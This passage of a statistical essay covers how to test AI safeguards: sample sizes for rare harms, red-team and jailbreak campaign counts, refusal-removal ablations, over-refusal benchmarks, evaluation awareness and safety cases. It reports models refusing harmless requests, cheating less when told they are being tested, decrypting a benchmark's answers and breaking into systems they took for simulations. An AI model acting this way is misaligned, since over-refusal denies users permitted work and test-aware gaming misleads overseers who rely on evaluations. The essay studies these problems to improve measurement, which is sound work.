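where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the 5% level. The answer is about 4.7 million sessions per group. Those sessions would contain about 47 harms without the safeguard and 24 with it. A test a tenth as large would expect about five harms against two, a difference that could easily be chance.

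When a test finds no harm at all, the result still leaves room for some. If each trial independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

**3 ÷ n**

So 300 trials without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1%. The table shows how both requirements grow as harm becomes rarer.

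| Harm rate | Sessions per group to detect a halving | Harmless trials needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 4,700 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 47,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 470,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 4.7 million | About 300,000 |

The largest companies have enough users for a test with two groups of 4.7 million. In its first statement on the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the two groups would be less than 2% of them. A harm that affected 1 in 100,000 of the 500 million would still affect 5,000 people. A smaller company with 50,000 sessions a month would need almost 16 years to fill both groups.

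Finding the harms is difficult too. If an automated reviewer wrongly reports harm in 1 session in 10,000, it will raise about 470 false alarms in each group, far more than the 47 or 24 real cases. Relying on its counts alone would raise the number of sessions needed to more than 67 million per group. Having people check every alarm would take much less effort, since each group would have only about 500.

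### Clean results before release

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will still give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time.

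Such tests can still be useful. If a model's harm rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14, by Kaur's formula. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the odds change by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result. There is therefore a good statistical argument for taking individual incidents seriously when harms are rare.

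The calculation requires independent trials, but a skilled attacker's attempts aren't independent. If an attacker sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Testers of Anthropic's newer classifiers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. Even if every attempt were independent, two equally secure systems would produce a gap at least that favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time, and dependence between attempts makes the evidence of improvement weaker still.

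One good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's example, a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single campaign that fails to elicit harm then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. To know those percentages, testers need to try the procedure on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable, which developers rarely report doing.

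A clean result is also weak evidence about ordinary use if the test prompts are unlike real requests. Williams and colleagues address this by taking past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The method can't show how users would react to the new replies. A simulation of 1 million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

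### Users who affect each other

Random assignment gives misleading results if one group's treatment affects the other group. Suppose each group contains 50 attackers, and a safeguard stops everyone in its group. If 25 of the blocked attackers borrow accounts from the control group, the control group will have 75 successful attacks instead of 50, and the safeguard will appear to prevent more harm than it does. Assigning whole organisations or regions reduces this problem, but it makes the observations less independent, so the test has to be larger.

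A model's memory can also carry effects from one version to another, because a user who switches versions halfway through a test may bring a history that the first version helped to create. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

Short tests miss effects that take time to develop. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short tests can also miss successful attacks, because attackers learn as they go. When Anthropic invited the public to break its classifiers in February 2025, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh.

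### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

In the 4.7-million-session test, about 24 more harms would occur in the control group than in the group with the safeguard. Most people would probably accept that many extra rude replies to find out whether the safeguard works, but not that many extra deaths, especially since the victims may never have used the product and so could not have agreed to the test.

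A control group is easiest to justify when a company doesn't know whether a safeguard helps, or suspects that it blocks a lot of legitimate work. If the company can only introduce the safeguard gradually, it can randomize the order, as in the earlier example of the forty divisions, without delaying anyone's protection. It should also decide in advance how many harms would end the test early.

For severe harms, the company can keep a proven safeguard in both groups and add the new one to only one of them. It can also randomise only borderline requests, where it is least sure that blocking is right, and block clearly dangerous ones for everyone. The company could then measure how much blocking borderline requests hinders legitimate users, without giving obvious attackers a chance to get through.

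## What can a benchmark ablation show?

In a benchmark ablation, researchers switch off one component of a system, ask the same questions again and compare the scores. This exposes no users to harm, so the component can even be a safeguard against severe misuse. Both versions of the system are tested on the same tasks, whereas randomly assigning users to the versions makes the tasks similar only on average. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, and removing the component changed nothing else, then that component caused the difference.

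Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. Even a study that meets them can mislead if its questions don't cover the tasks the safeguard affects, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### What should the control be?

For a runtime filter, the control is simply the same model with the filter off. For safety training, researchers have four main options:

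| Control | What the comparison measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any training as an assistant | All the later training together | It barely follows instructions, so much of the difference has nothing to do with safety |
| Model trained only to be helpful | The effect of adding safety training | Companies rarely release one, and it may have had some safety training |
| Model given an equal amount of neutral training | The effect of the safety examples themselves | Someone has to train a second model, on neutral examples of similar quality |
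| Copy with its refusal behaviour removed | Whatever the removal changed | The removal can damage other abilities or leave some safety behaviour in place |

The choice of model or control can change the conclusion. The 2022 results from OpenAI and Anthropic provide little evidence about refusals because both companies used base models, and Huang and colleagues' results are hard to interpret without a neutral control.

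In their August 2026 study of costs across languages, Yoon and colleagues chose copies of the released models with the refusal behaviour removed. They rejected base models because these often can't hold a coherent conversation. They thought a helpful-only model would be ideal, but companies keep theirs private, and outsiders can't check that such a model has had no safety training. The worry about safety training seems fair, since Anthropic describes its helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 as having "reduced safety training", which isn't the same as none. The researchers also couldn't retrain the released models without the safety examples, because the developers haven't published that data. Removing refusals requires no new training data, so it avoids one possible confounder.

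Yoon and colleagues gave four open models and their copies 300 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model compared each pair of answers for helpfulness, once in each order. The "safety cost" is the copy's share of the wins. The two models' shares add up to 100%, so 50% means the judge found them equally helpful. The last column shows how often each copy gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts in English, compared with 5% to 8% for the original models.

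| Model | Safety cost in English | Mean cost in the other five languages | Difference (points) | Unsafe answers from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 37% | +19 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 39% | +11 | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 51% | +1 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% | −10 | 79% |

According to the paper's abstract, non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. That is true for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but the difference is negligible for Llama and reversed for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because Qwen3's safety training does not take effect in other languages. This looks doubtful, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to only 3–10% of harmful prompts in every language they tested.

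The Llama result is hard to interpret because its control seems incomplete. The copy still answered safely about 70% of the time, so Llama may treat languages evenly, or the two versions may be too similar to show a difference.

The costs for Gemma and Qwen2.5 are below 50% in every language, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model, even on prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke needless refusals. Safety training may have made these models more helpful, or removing refusals from the copies may have damaged them. Gemma's copy scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary tasks, depending on the language. The study is therefore poor evidence about the absolute effect of safety training on helpfulness. It can still show a difference between languages if the damage was about equal in all of them.

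Yoon and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on ordinary prompts, which shouldn't trigger any safety behaviour. The gap between English and the other languages nearly disappeared for Qwen2.5, but for Gemma it was still 6.2 points, about a third of the original 19.3. When they compared only answers of similar length, the gap shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. So some of the gap probably comes from the copies and from the judge's bias toward longer answers, but a good part of it remains after both checks.

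They also built the more expensive control for one family. They trained two versions of a small Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, adding 20,000 English safety examples for one and 20,000 neutral multilingual examples for the other. The safety cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in four other languages. They left out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly to judge. Comparing the larger Qwen3 model with its copy had given 57% and 48% for the same languages. This agreement suggests the copy was a reasonable stand-in, at least for Qwen3. It doesn't confirm the result for Gemma or Qwen2.5, where the safety cost is higher for non-English users.

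A figure of 42% also means the judge preferred the safety-trained version in those four languages, even though its extra examples were all in English. Perhaps the safety examples had better-written answers. A neutral control is fair only if its examples are as good as the safety examples they replace, and using the same number of examples doesn't show that they are.

### How large a loss can chance hide?

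Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and a developer wants to know whether a safeguard lowers that score. If the two runs are statistically independent, for instance because each uses its own random sample of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

**1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 5 points**

Asking both versions the same questions helps, because a hard question is then hard for both. All that matters is how often one version is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 10% of the questions, the margin is

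**1.96 × √(0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.8 points**

A result of "no significant drop" is therefore compatible with a loss of 3 points. If the safeguard lowers the score by 3 points, the paired test will miss the drop about 43% of the time, and the independent test about 79%. A company that wants to report no drop has a reason to prefer a small test.

The remedy is a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that the developer will still call negligible. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the procedure. The developer fixes the margin before the test, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and claims non-inferiority only if every loss in the interval is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 2 points, a measured drop of half a point on the 500 paired questions would not support the claim, because the interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a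 gain of 2.3. If a test is too small to rule out a loss larger than the margin, the developer has to collect more data before claiming that any loss is negligible.

The number of paired questions needed for an 80% chance of success, if the safeguard really has no effect, is about

**n = 7.85 × (share of answers that differ) ÷ margin²**

If 10% of answers differ, confirming a 2-point margin requires about 2,000 questions, and confirming a 1-point margin requires almost 8,000. With 500 questions, the developer could expect to confirm only a margin of about 4 points.

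The margin should depend on how much loss users would mind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, set a 2-point margin in advance and describes it as the smallest its paired comparison could show. This sensibly avoids promising too much precision. But if users would mind losing one point, the developer needs a test large enough to support a smaller margin.

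Margins seem rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run with less compute, was as good as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance, and five reported too little to assess. These claims have the same form as "the filter has no effect on capability", though they aren't about safety. More broadly, *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

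Singh also shows that models with similar average scores can differ on many individual questions. Two compressed copies of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one copy was right and the other wrong. Similarly, a safeguard could make a model worse for one group's work with little change in the average, if scores happened to rise elsewhere. Publishing the result for every question would let a biologist check the biology questions separately.

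### The same test, run again

The margins above cover only the chance involved in which questions the benchmark includes. Scores also move when nobody changes anything of interest.

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise, and recommend several independent runs of each task.

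Training adds more variation. The random seed determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with new seeds, and changing nothing else, moved its score roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions. The seed can also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

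This is a much bigger problem for studies of safety training than for studies of filters, because two separately trained models would differ somewhat even if the safety examples had no effect. Adding questions to the benchmark only makes the measurements of those two models more precise, so the researcher has to train several models with the safety examples and several without. That is expensive, and few of the studies of safety training described earlier report doing it.

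The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, partly because fewer tasks crashed and partly because extra memory let it use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about score gaps smaller than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

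An ablation that runs both versions on the same machines avoids most of these problems, but comparing a new score with one that another team published last year does not. Time limits could still distort a well-matched test, since a safeguard that slows every step may make the model run out of time on long tasks. The measured loss of capability would then depend on how long the limit was.

The grading method can change a benchmark score enough to hide the effect of an intervention. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on a maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

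How testers treat errors matters especially in ablations of safeguards. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the resources for version 4.0, and report that the remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. A tester who discards errors as technical failures would omit part of the performance loss that the ablation is supposed to measure.

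### Does the benchmark include the affected work?

Even with ten thousand questions and perfectly matched models, an ablation will find no loss if none of the questions involves the work that the safeguard disrupts. Anthropic's first tests of its word limit for Claude Code missed a 3% drop that a broader set later revealed. Old benchmarks are also often too easy, and a model can get worse at difficult work and still answer easy questions correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together.

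Over-refusal tests go some way towards filling the gap. XSTest uses harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones because of a word with two meanings, a figure of speech, or a safe target or context. OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that sound toxic, across ten categories such as privacy, violence and deception. OR-Bench-Hard is the subset closest to the line between safe and unsafe. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each and counted refusals:

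| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | OR-Bench-Hard in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 | 1 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 | 1 | 22 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 3 | 17 | 16 |

In English, a developer who used only OR-Bench would conclude that over-refusal was almost solved, while one who used OR-Bench-Hard would find that Gemma refused more than a fifth of harmless requests. In Vietnamese, Gemma refused more than half. The samples are small, so 10 refusals out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%, but sampling error can't explain a jump from 1 refusal to 22.

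These counts also show why over-refusal tests need a control. Qwen2.5 refused nine of the XSTest prompts, and its copy refused seven. Some of those seven refusals may have survived the removal, and others may have had nothing to do with safety, such as replies that the model didn't have the information. Someone who tested only the released model might have attributed all nine refusals to safety training.

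The four models are open and predate the current generation, and newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, "rarely over-refused benign requests" in its standard evaluations. But Anthropic also says in the same document that it temporarily chose a wider safety margin for that model's cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce their false positives. A model can refuse very few harmless requests while the classifier in front of it blocks many more, so an over-refusal test has to include the classifier to measure what customers experience.

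XSTest and OR-Bench also consist mostly of short questions that don't say who is asking. They don't include a week of authorised penetration testing or a virologist's analysis of a new strain, and I know of few public tests that do.

 

Such tests are hard to write because the same request can be legitimate from a security engineer and dangerous from a thief. Each test would have to specify who is asking and what permission they have.

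### Safety scores that measure capability

The choice of safety benchmark can mislead too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general capability tests. On many of the safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. For example, a model that knows more facts will score higher on a truthfulness test built on common misconceptions, even if it is no more honest.

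If a safety score partly measures knowledge, it will rise with capability whatever effect the intervention had on safety. This weakens the score as evidence that safety and capability improve together. Comparing the model with a control that had an equal amount of neutral training would help, since both should gain about the same general knowledge.

Later evidence suggests that the link between capability and safety depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, but it gave harmless responses slightly less often in single exchanges. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. *EvalSafetyGap*, which reviewed 373 studies, says the relationship between capability scores and robust safety is not yet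 well characterised. It found no broad safety protocol that testers had applied consistently to the leading models.

### Models that recognise tests

More capable models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is another way capability can raise a safety score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures on it from Anthropic's own audits. An investigator reviewed each transcript with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

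| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These transcripts come from audits of behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the model recognises a maths benchmark or mistakes real work for a test. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A reader who knows that it influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts still can't tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than the audit suggests.

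Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This is itself an ablation, with that line as the component. It covers a single environment and an unusually blunt hint, but it bears directly on cheema's question because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model.

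Other research found that awareness can make models behave better. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with harmful prompts if it thinks that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's models similarly broke into real systems that they took to be simulations. Since awareness can make behaviour better or worse, testers can't correct for it by assuming that every safety score is a little too good. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

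A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. Safety training that stopped this would lower the model's score, and in an ablation the drop would look like lost capability even though the model had only stopped cheating.

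An ablation that uses the same model in both conditions can still mislead, because the intervention may work mainly when the model suspects a test. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that safety training cuts harmful actions from 20% to 4% in obvious tests, but only from 20% to 14% in realistic ones. The usual ablation, run on obvious tests, would measure a reduction of 16 percentage points, but users would get a reduction of 6. The ablation could also exaggerate the training's side effects if the trained model refuses more harmless requests when it thinks someone is grading it.

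Researchers can check whether the measured effect depends on the model knowing that it is in a test by running the ablation twice, once with obvious test scenarios and once with realistic ones. Anthropic may also have a more direct method. Its system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, has a section on inhibiting the internal representations of what Anthropic calls evaluation awareness. Repeating the ablation with these representations inhibited would show how much of the effect depends on that awareness.

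## What evidence each kind of claim should need

Several groups have set standards for related kinds of claim: the results of trials in which people use AI, the judgements that AI systems make about individuals, arguments that a system is safe, and advertising. Large parts of these standards can be reused to judge whether a safeguard makes a model better or worse, although none was designed for that purpose.

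### Trials in which people use AI

The four questions in the first section come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026. It also adds a fifth principle, that outsiders should be able to check a study, and turns all five into 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign who gets access to an AI system.

The strictest guideline concerns the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result when the p-value is below 0.05, but the guidelines set the limit at 0.005 for a new causal claim about AI. If researchers test 1,000 interventions, of which 100 work, and each test has 80% power, they will detect about 80 of the 100. They will also get about 45 false positives at the usual limit, which is more than a third of their positive results,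 compared with four or five at the stricter limit.

Keeping the same power under the stricter limit takes about 70% more data, so the rerouting test that needed 630,000 tasks per group would need almost 1.1 million.

Under the guidelines, some well-known results would count only as "suggestive". METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% has a p-value of about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval, and the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a p-value of about 0.04. The gain in software engineering that OpenAI measured after training a model in honesty and caution would easily meet the guidelines' standard.

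The stricter limit makes it easier for a company to report that a safeguard caused "no significant loss of capability", because fewer real losses will reach significance at 0.005 than at 0.05. The limit therefore makes sense for claims that an effect exists, but not for claims that a safeguard causes no meaningful loss, which need a non-inferiority margin.

The guidelines also grade studies by how much outsiders can check. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At higher levels they share their data and code, an independent party confirms that everything is there and works, and other teams repeat the analysis or the whole study. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original number. If AI research is similar, readers should trust the direction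 of a published effect more than its size.

Almost all of this applies to a live test of a safeguard, which also randomises people. A benchmark ablation has no participants, so the rules on consent, attention checks and experience with AI do not apply. Researchers should still choose one main outcome in advance, fix the model version, score both conditions the same way and disclose who paid. They also need some rules that the guidelines lack. Someone comparing two training methods should train several models with each, and someone testing a classifier should report what happened to the tasks it blocked. Nobody has yet shown that following the 33 guidelines improves research, a limitation stated in the guidelines.

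### Claims that go further than their evidence

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each important claim that an AI system makes about a person. In their main example, an employer uses a model that predicts whether applicants will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer automatically rejects applicants with low scores. The employer is relying on the claims that the forecast is accurate for applicants, that it measures diligence, and that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment. Good evidence for the first claim does not support the other two.

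A Validity Case states the claim, the evidence, what could undermine it, where it applies, and who has to answer a challenge. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must restate or withdraw it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and only that use may go ahead.
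- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

The proposal is untested, and it concerns claims about people rather than safeguards. But most of the disputes in the earlier sections would fit the second or third finding, and classifying them this way is more helpful than asking whether a claim is true or false.

Randomised trials need this kind of scrutiny too, because a trial provides evidence only about the outcomes it measured. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 interface improved students' work during practice, but when the researchers took it away, those students did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided that harm. A trial that measured only practice would have missed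 the harm, which was the main reason for having the safeguards.

A larger dataset often can't provide the missing support for a causal claim, because if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind will never show which is right. Databricks's 12-fold ratio, for example, would have left the same doubt about company size even with ten times as many customers.

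There is a standard formula for how much a confounder can distort such a comparison. Let X₁ record whether a company uses governance (1 or 0), let X₂ record whether it is large (1 or 0), and let β₂ be the number of extra projects that large companies run. If the analyst leaves size out, the estimated effect of governance is wrong by

**β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) ÷ Var(X₁)**

For yes-or-no variables, the fraction is the share of large companies among adopters minus their share among everyone else. In the invented example from the section on governance, a large company ran 80 more projects than a small one. Large companies made up 81.6% of adopters and 2.2% of the rest, a difference of 79.4 percentage points. Multiplying 80 by 0.794 gives 63.5 projects, which is the whole gap between the adopters' average of 69.3 and the others' 5.8.

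The formula is useful to vendors as well as sceptics. The difference in shares can't exceed 100%, so if large companies ran only 20 more projects than small ones, size could explain at most 20 of the 63.5. A vendor who can't run an experiment could at least publish this calculation for the obvious confounders, though it wouldn't show which way cause and effect run.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used them for a long time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families:

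| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Red-team tests, user studies |
| Comparative | Benchmark scores against an older system or a human |
| Model-based | A simulation that estimates the chance of harm |
| Expert-derived | Specialists' structured judgement of how likely a failure is |
| Formal | A mathematical proof that a program can't leave its sandbox |
| Operational | Logs and incident records from real use |
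| Mechanistic | An analysis of what inside the model produces a refusal |

The families of evidence aren't ranked. An incident report counts as operational evidence, and its weight depends on the argument it supports. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a system keeps crashing after long use. The engineers suspect a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating, then fix the memory problem, and the crashes stop. Testing the rival explanations turns what would have been an anecdote about crashes into part of a causal argument.

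Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses in the studies. Many claimed that a system was "no worse" than another without establishing that the other was safe, or without setting a numerical limit. Many didn't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most about 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

The first weakness gets worse over time. A company that allows each release to be up to 2 points worse than the last could lose 10 points over five releases, even if every release passed its test. Also comparing each release with a fixed early version would prevent this.

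OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review of the model and its safeguards before a model moved from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

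A safety case has to show that a model's risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to show how the safeguards affect legitimate work. A model that refused every request could therefore have an excellent safety case. Anyone who wants evidence about the effect on legitimate work has to ask for it separately.

### Advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims before they publish them. Under the commission's 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence required depends on the product and the claim, the benefits if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that much.

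The commission has applied the rule to AI products. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, which is little better than a coin toss if half the samples are human. It also alleged that the underlying model suited only academic writing, so part of the problem was that Workado hadn't checked whether the result held for other kinds of text. An order that became final in August 2025 bars Workado from claiming its products are effective without reliable evidence.

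IntelliVision made a claim closer to one about safety when it said its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The commission alleged that the images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for the claim about bias. The order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025. Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The commission can also set aside a final order, as it did in December 2025 with one against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

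The rule covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. If a vendor of governance software uses an accurate ratio to suggest that its product causes more launches, it probably also needs evidence that it does. Research papers aren't usually advertising, but a company that quotes one in its sales material may have to defend the claim.

### Matching claims to evidence

The table below gives the minimum evidence each kind of claim should have, and something people often offer instead. It is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard.

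| Claim | Minimum evidence | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "This can happen" | One documented case that others can check | A story that nobody can trace |
| "This happens at rate r" | A count and a denominator | A collection of striking cases |
| "The intervention caused it" | A controlled comparison, or a replay in which only the intervention changes | A difference between adopters and non-adopters |
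| "It costs nothing important" | A margin fixed in advance, and an interval that excludes any larger loss | "No significant difference" |
| "It is worth having" | Harm and usefulness measured together | Fewer incidents, or happier users, alone |

The first row is easy to satisfy, because one case is enough to show that something can happen. But it is also easy to read too much into a case. It doesn't show that an agent acted on its own initiative if the agent's instructions are unknown, as they were at first with the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer.

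A claim about a rate needs a denominator in a unit that suits the reader, as the figures for Fable's safeguards showed. The researcher should also describe how thoroughly they searched for cases.

Replaying an incident supports a claim about one decision in that incident, so a general causal claim needs a controlled comparison over a fair sample of cases. A test of the claim that a safeguard disrupts nothing important has to include the work it is likely to disrupt.

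Many slogans combine several kinds of claim. "Our filter prevents attacks without slowing you down" makes a causal claim about attacks and a claim that the filter adds negligible delay. Good evidence for one claim often makes the other sound better supported than it is.

### A short reporting checklist

Whoever publishes a claim about a safety intervention should report seven things:

- the exact version of the intervention, and of the model it ran on
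- the control condition, including any other way it differed
- the main outcomes, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the data
- results for the groups most likely to be affected, such as security engineers or people writing in Thai
- the uncertainty, as an interval, and which sources of chance it covers
- who paid for the work, supplied the model or could veto publication
- which results the researchers withheld, and why

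Companies are most likely to skip the last item. If a safeguard has no effect and a company runs 20 independent tests at the usual 0.05 limit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. At the 0.005 limit, the chance is about 5%. Readers who see only the best result can't tell how many other tests the company ran. Some results have to stay private, for example because they would help attackers, but the company can still say how many tests it ran and what kind of information it removed.

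### One vendor's claim, rewritten

A hypothetical vendor advertises that its filter "makes AI agents 40% more productive, cuts incidents by 90% and has no effect on capability". Sixty customers bought the filter. In the six months after buying it, their agents completed 40% more tasks than in the six months before, and the number of incidents the customers reported fell from ten to one. The vendor also ran a benchmark of 1,000 general questions with and without the filter. With it, the model lost 23 correct answers and gained 17, so its score fell by 0.6 percentage points.

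The productivity claim is misleading without a comparison. The vendor's other customers completed 35% more tasks over the same period, presumably because the models improved. An honest version would be, "Agents at companies that bought our filter completed 40% more tasks, compared with 35% more at other companies." That difference is a weak reason to buy the filter, and the companies that bought it may have differed in other ways.

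A fall from ten incidents to one is unlikely to be chance. But companies often buy a filter just after a bad spell, when incidents would usually fall anyway. The vendor can therefore report the two counts but can't yet claim that the filter reduced incidents.

The benchmark result has a 95% interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.6. If the vendor had set a 2-point margin beforehand, it could now say that any loss on general questions was negligible by that standard. It didn't, so it should report the interval and let buyers judge. It should also mention that the benchmark contained no security work, where a filter of this kind would do the most damage.

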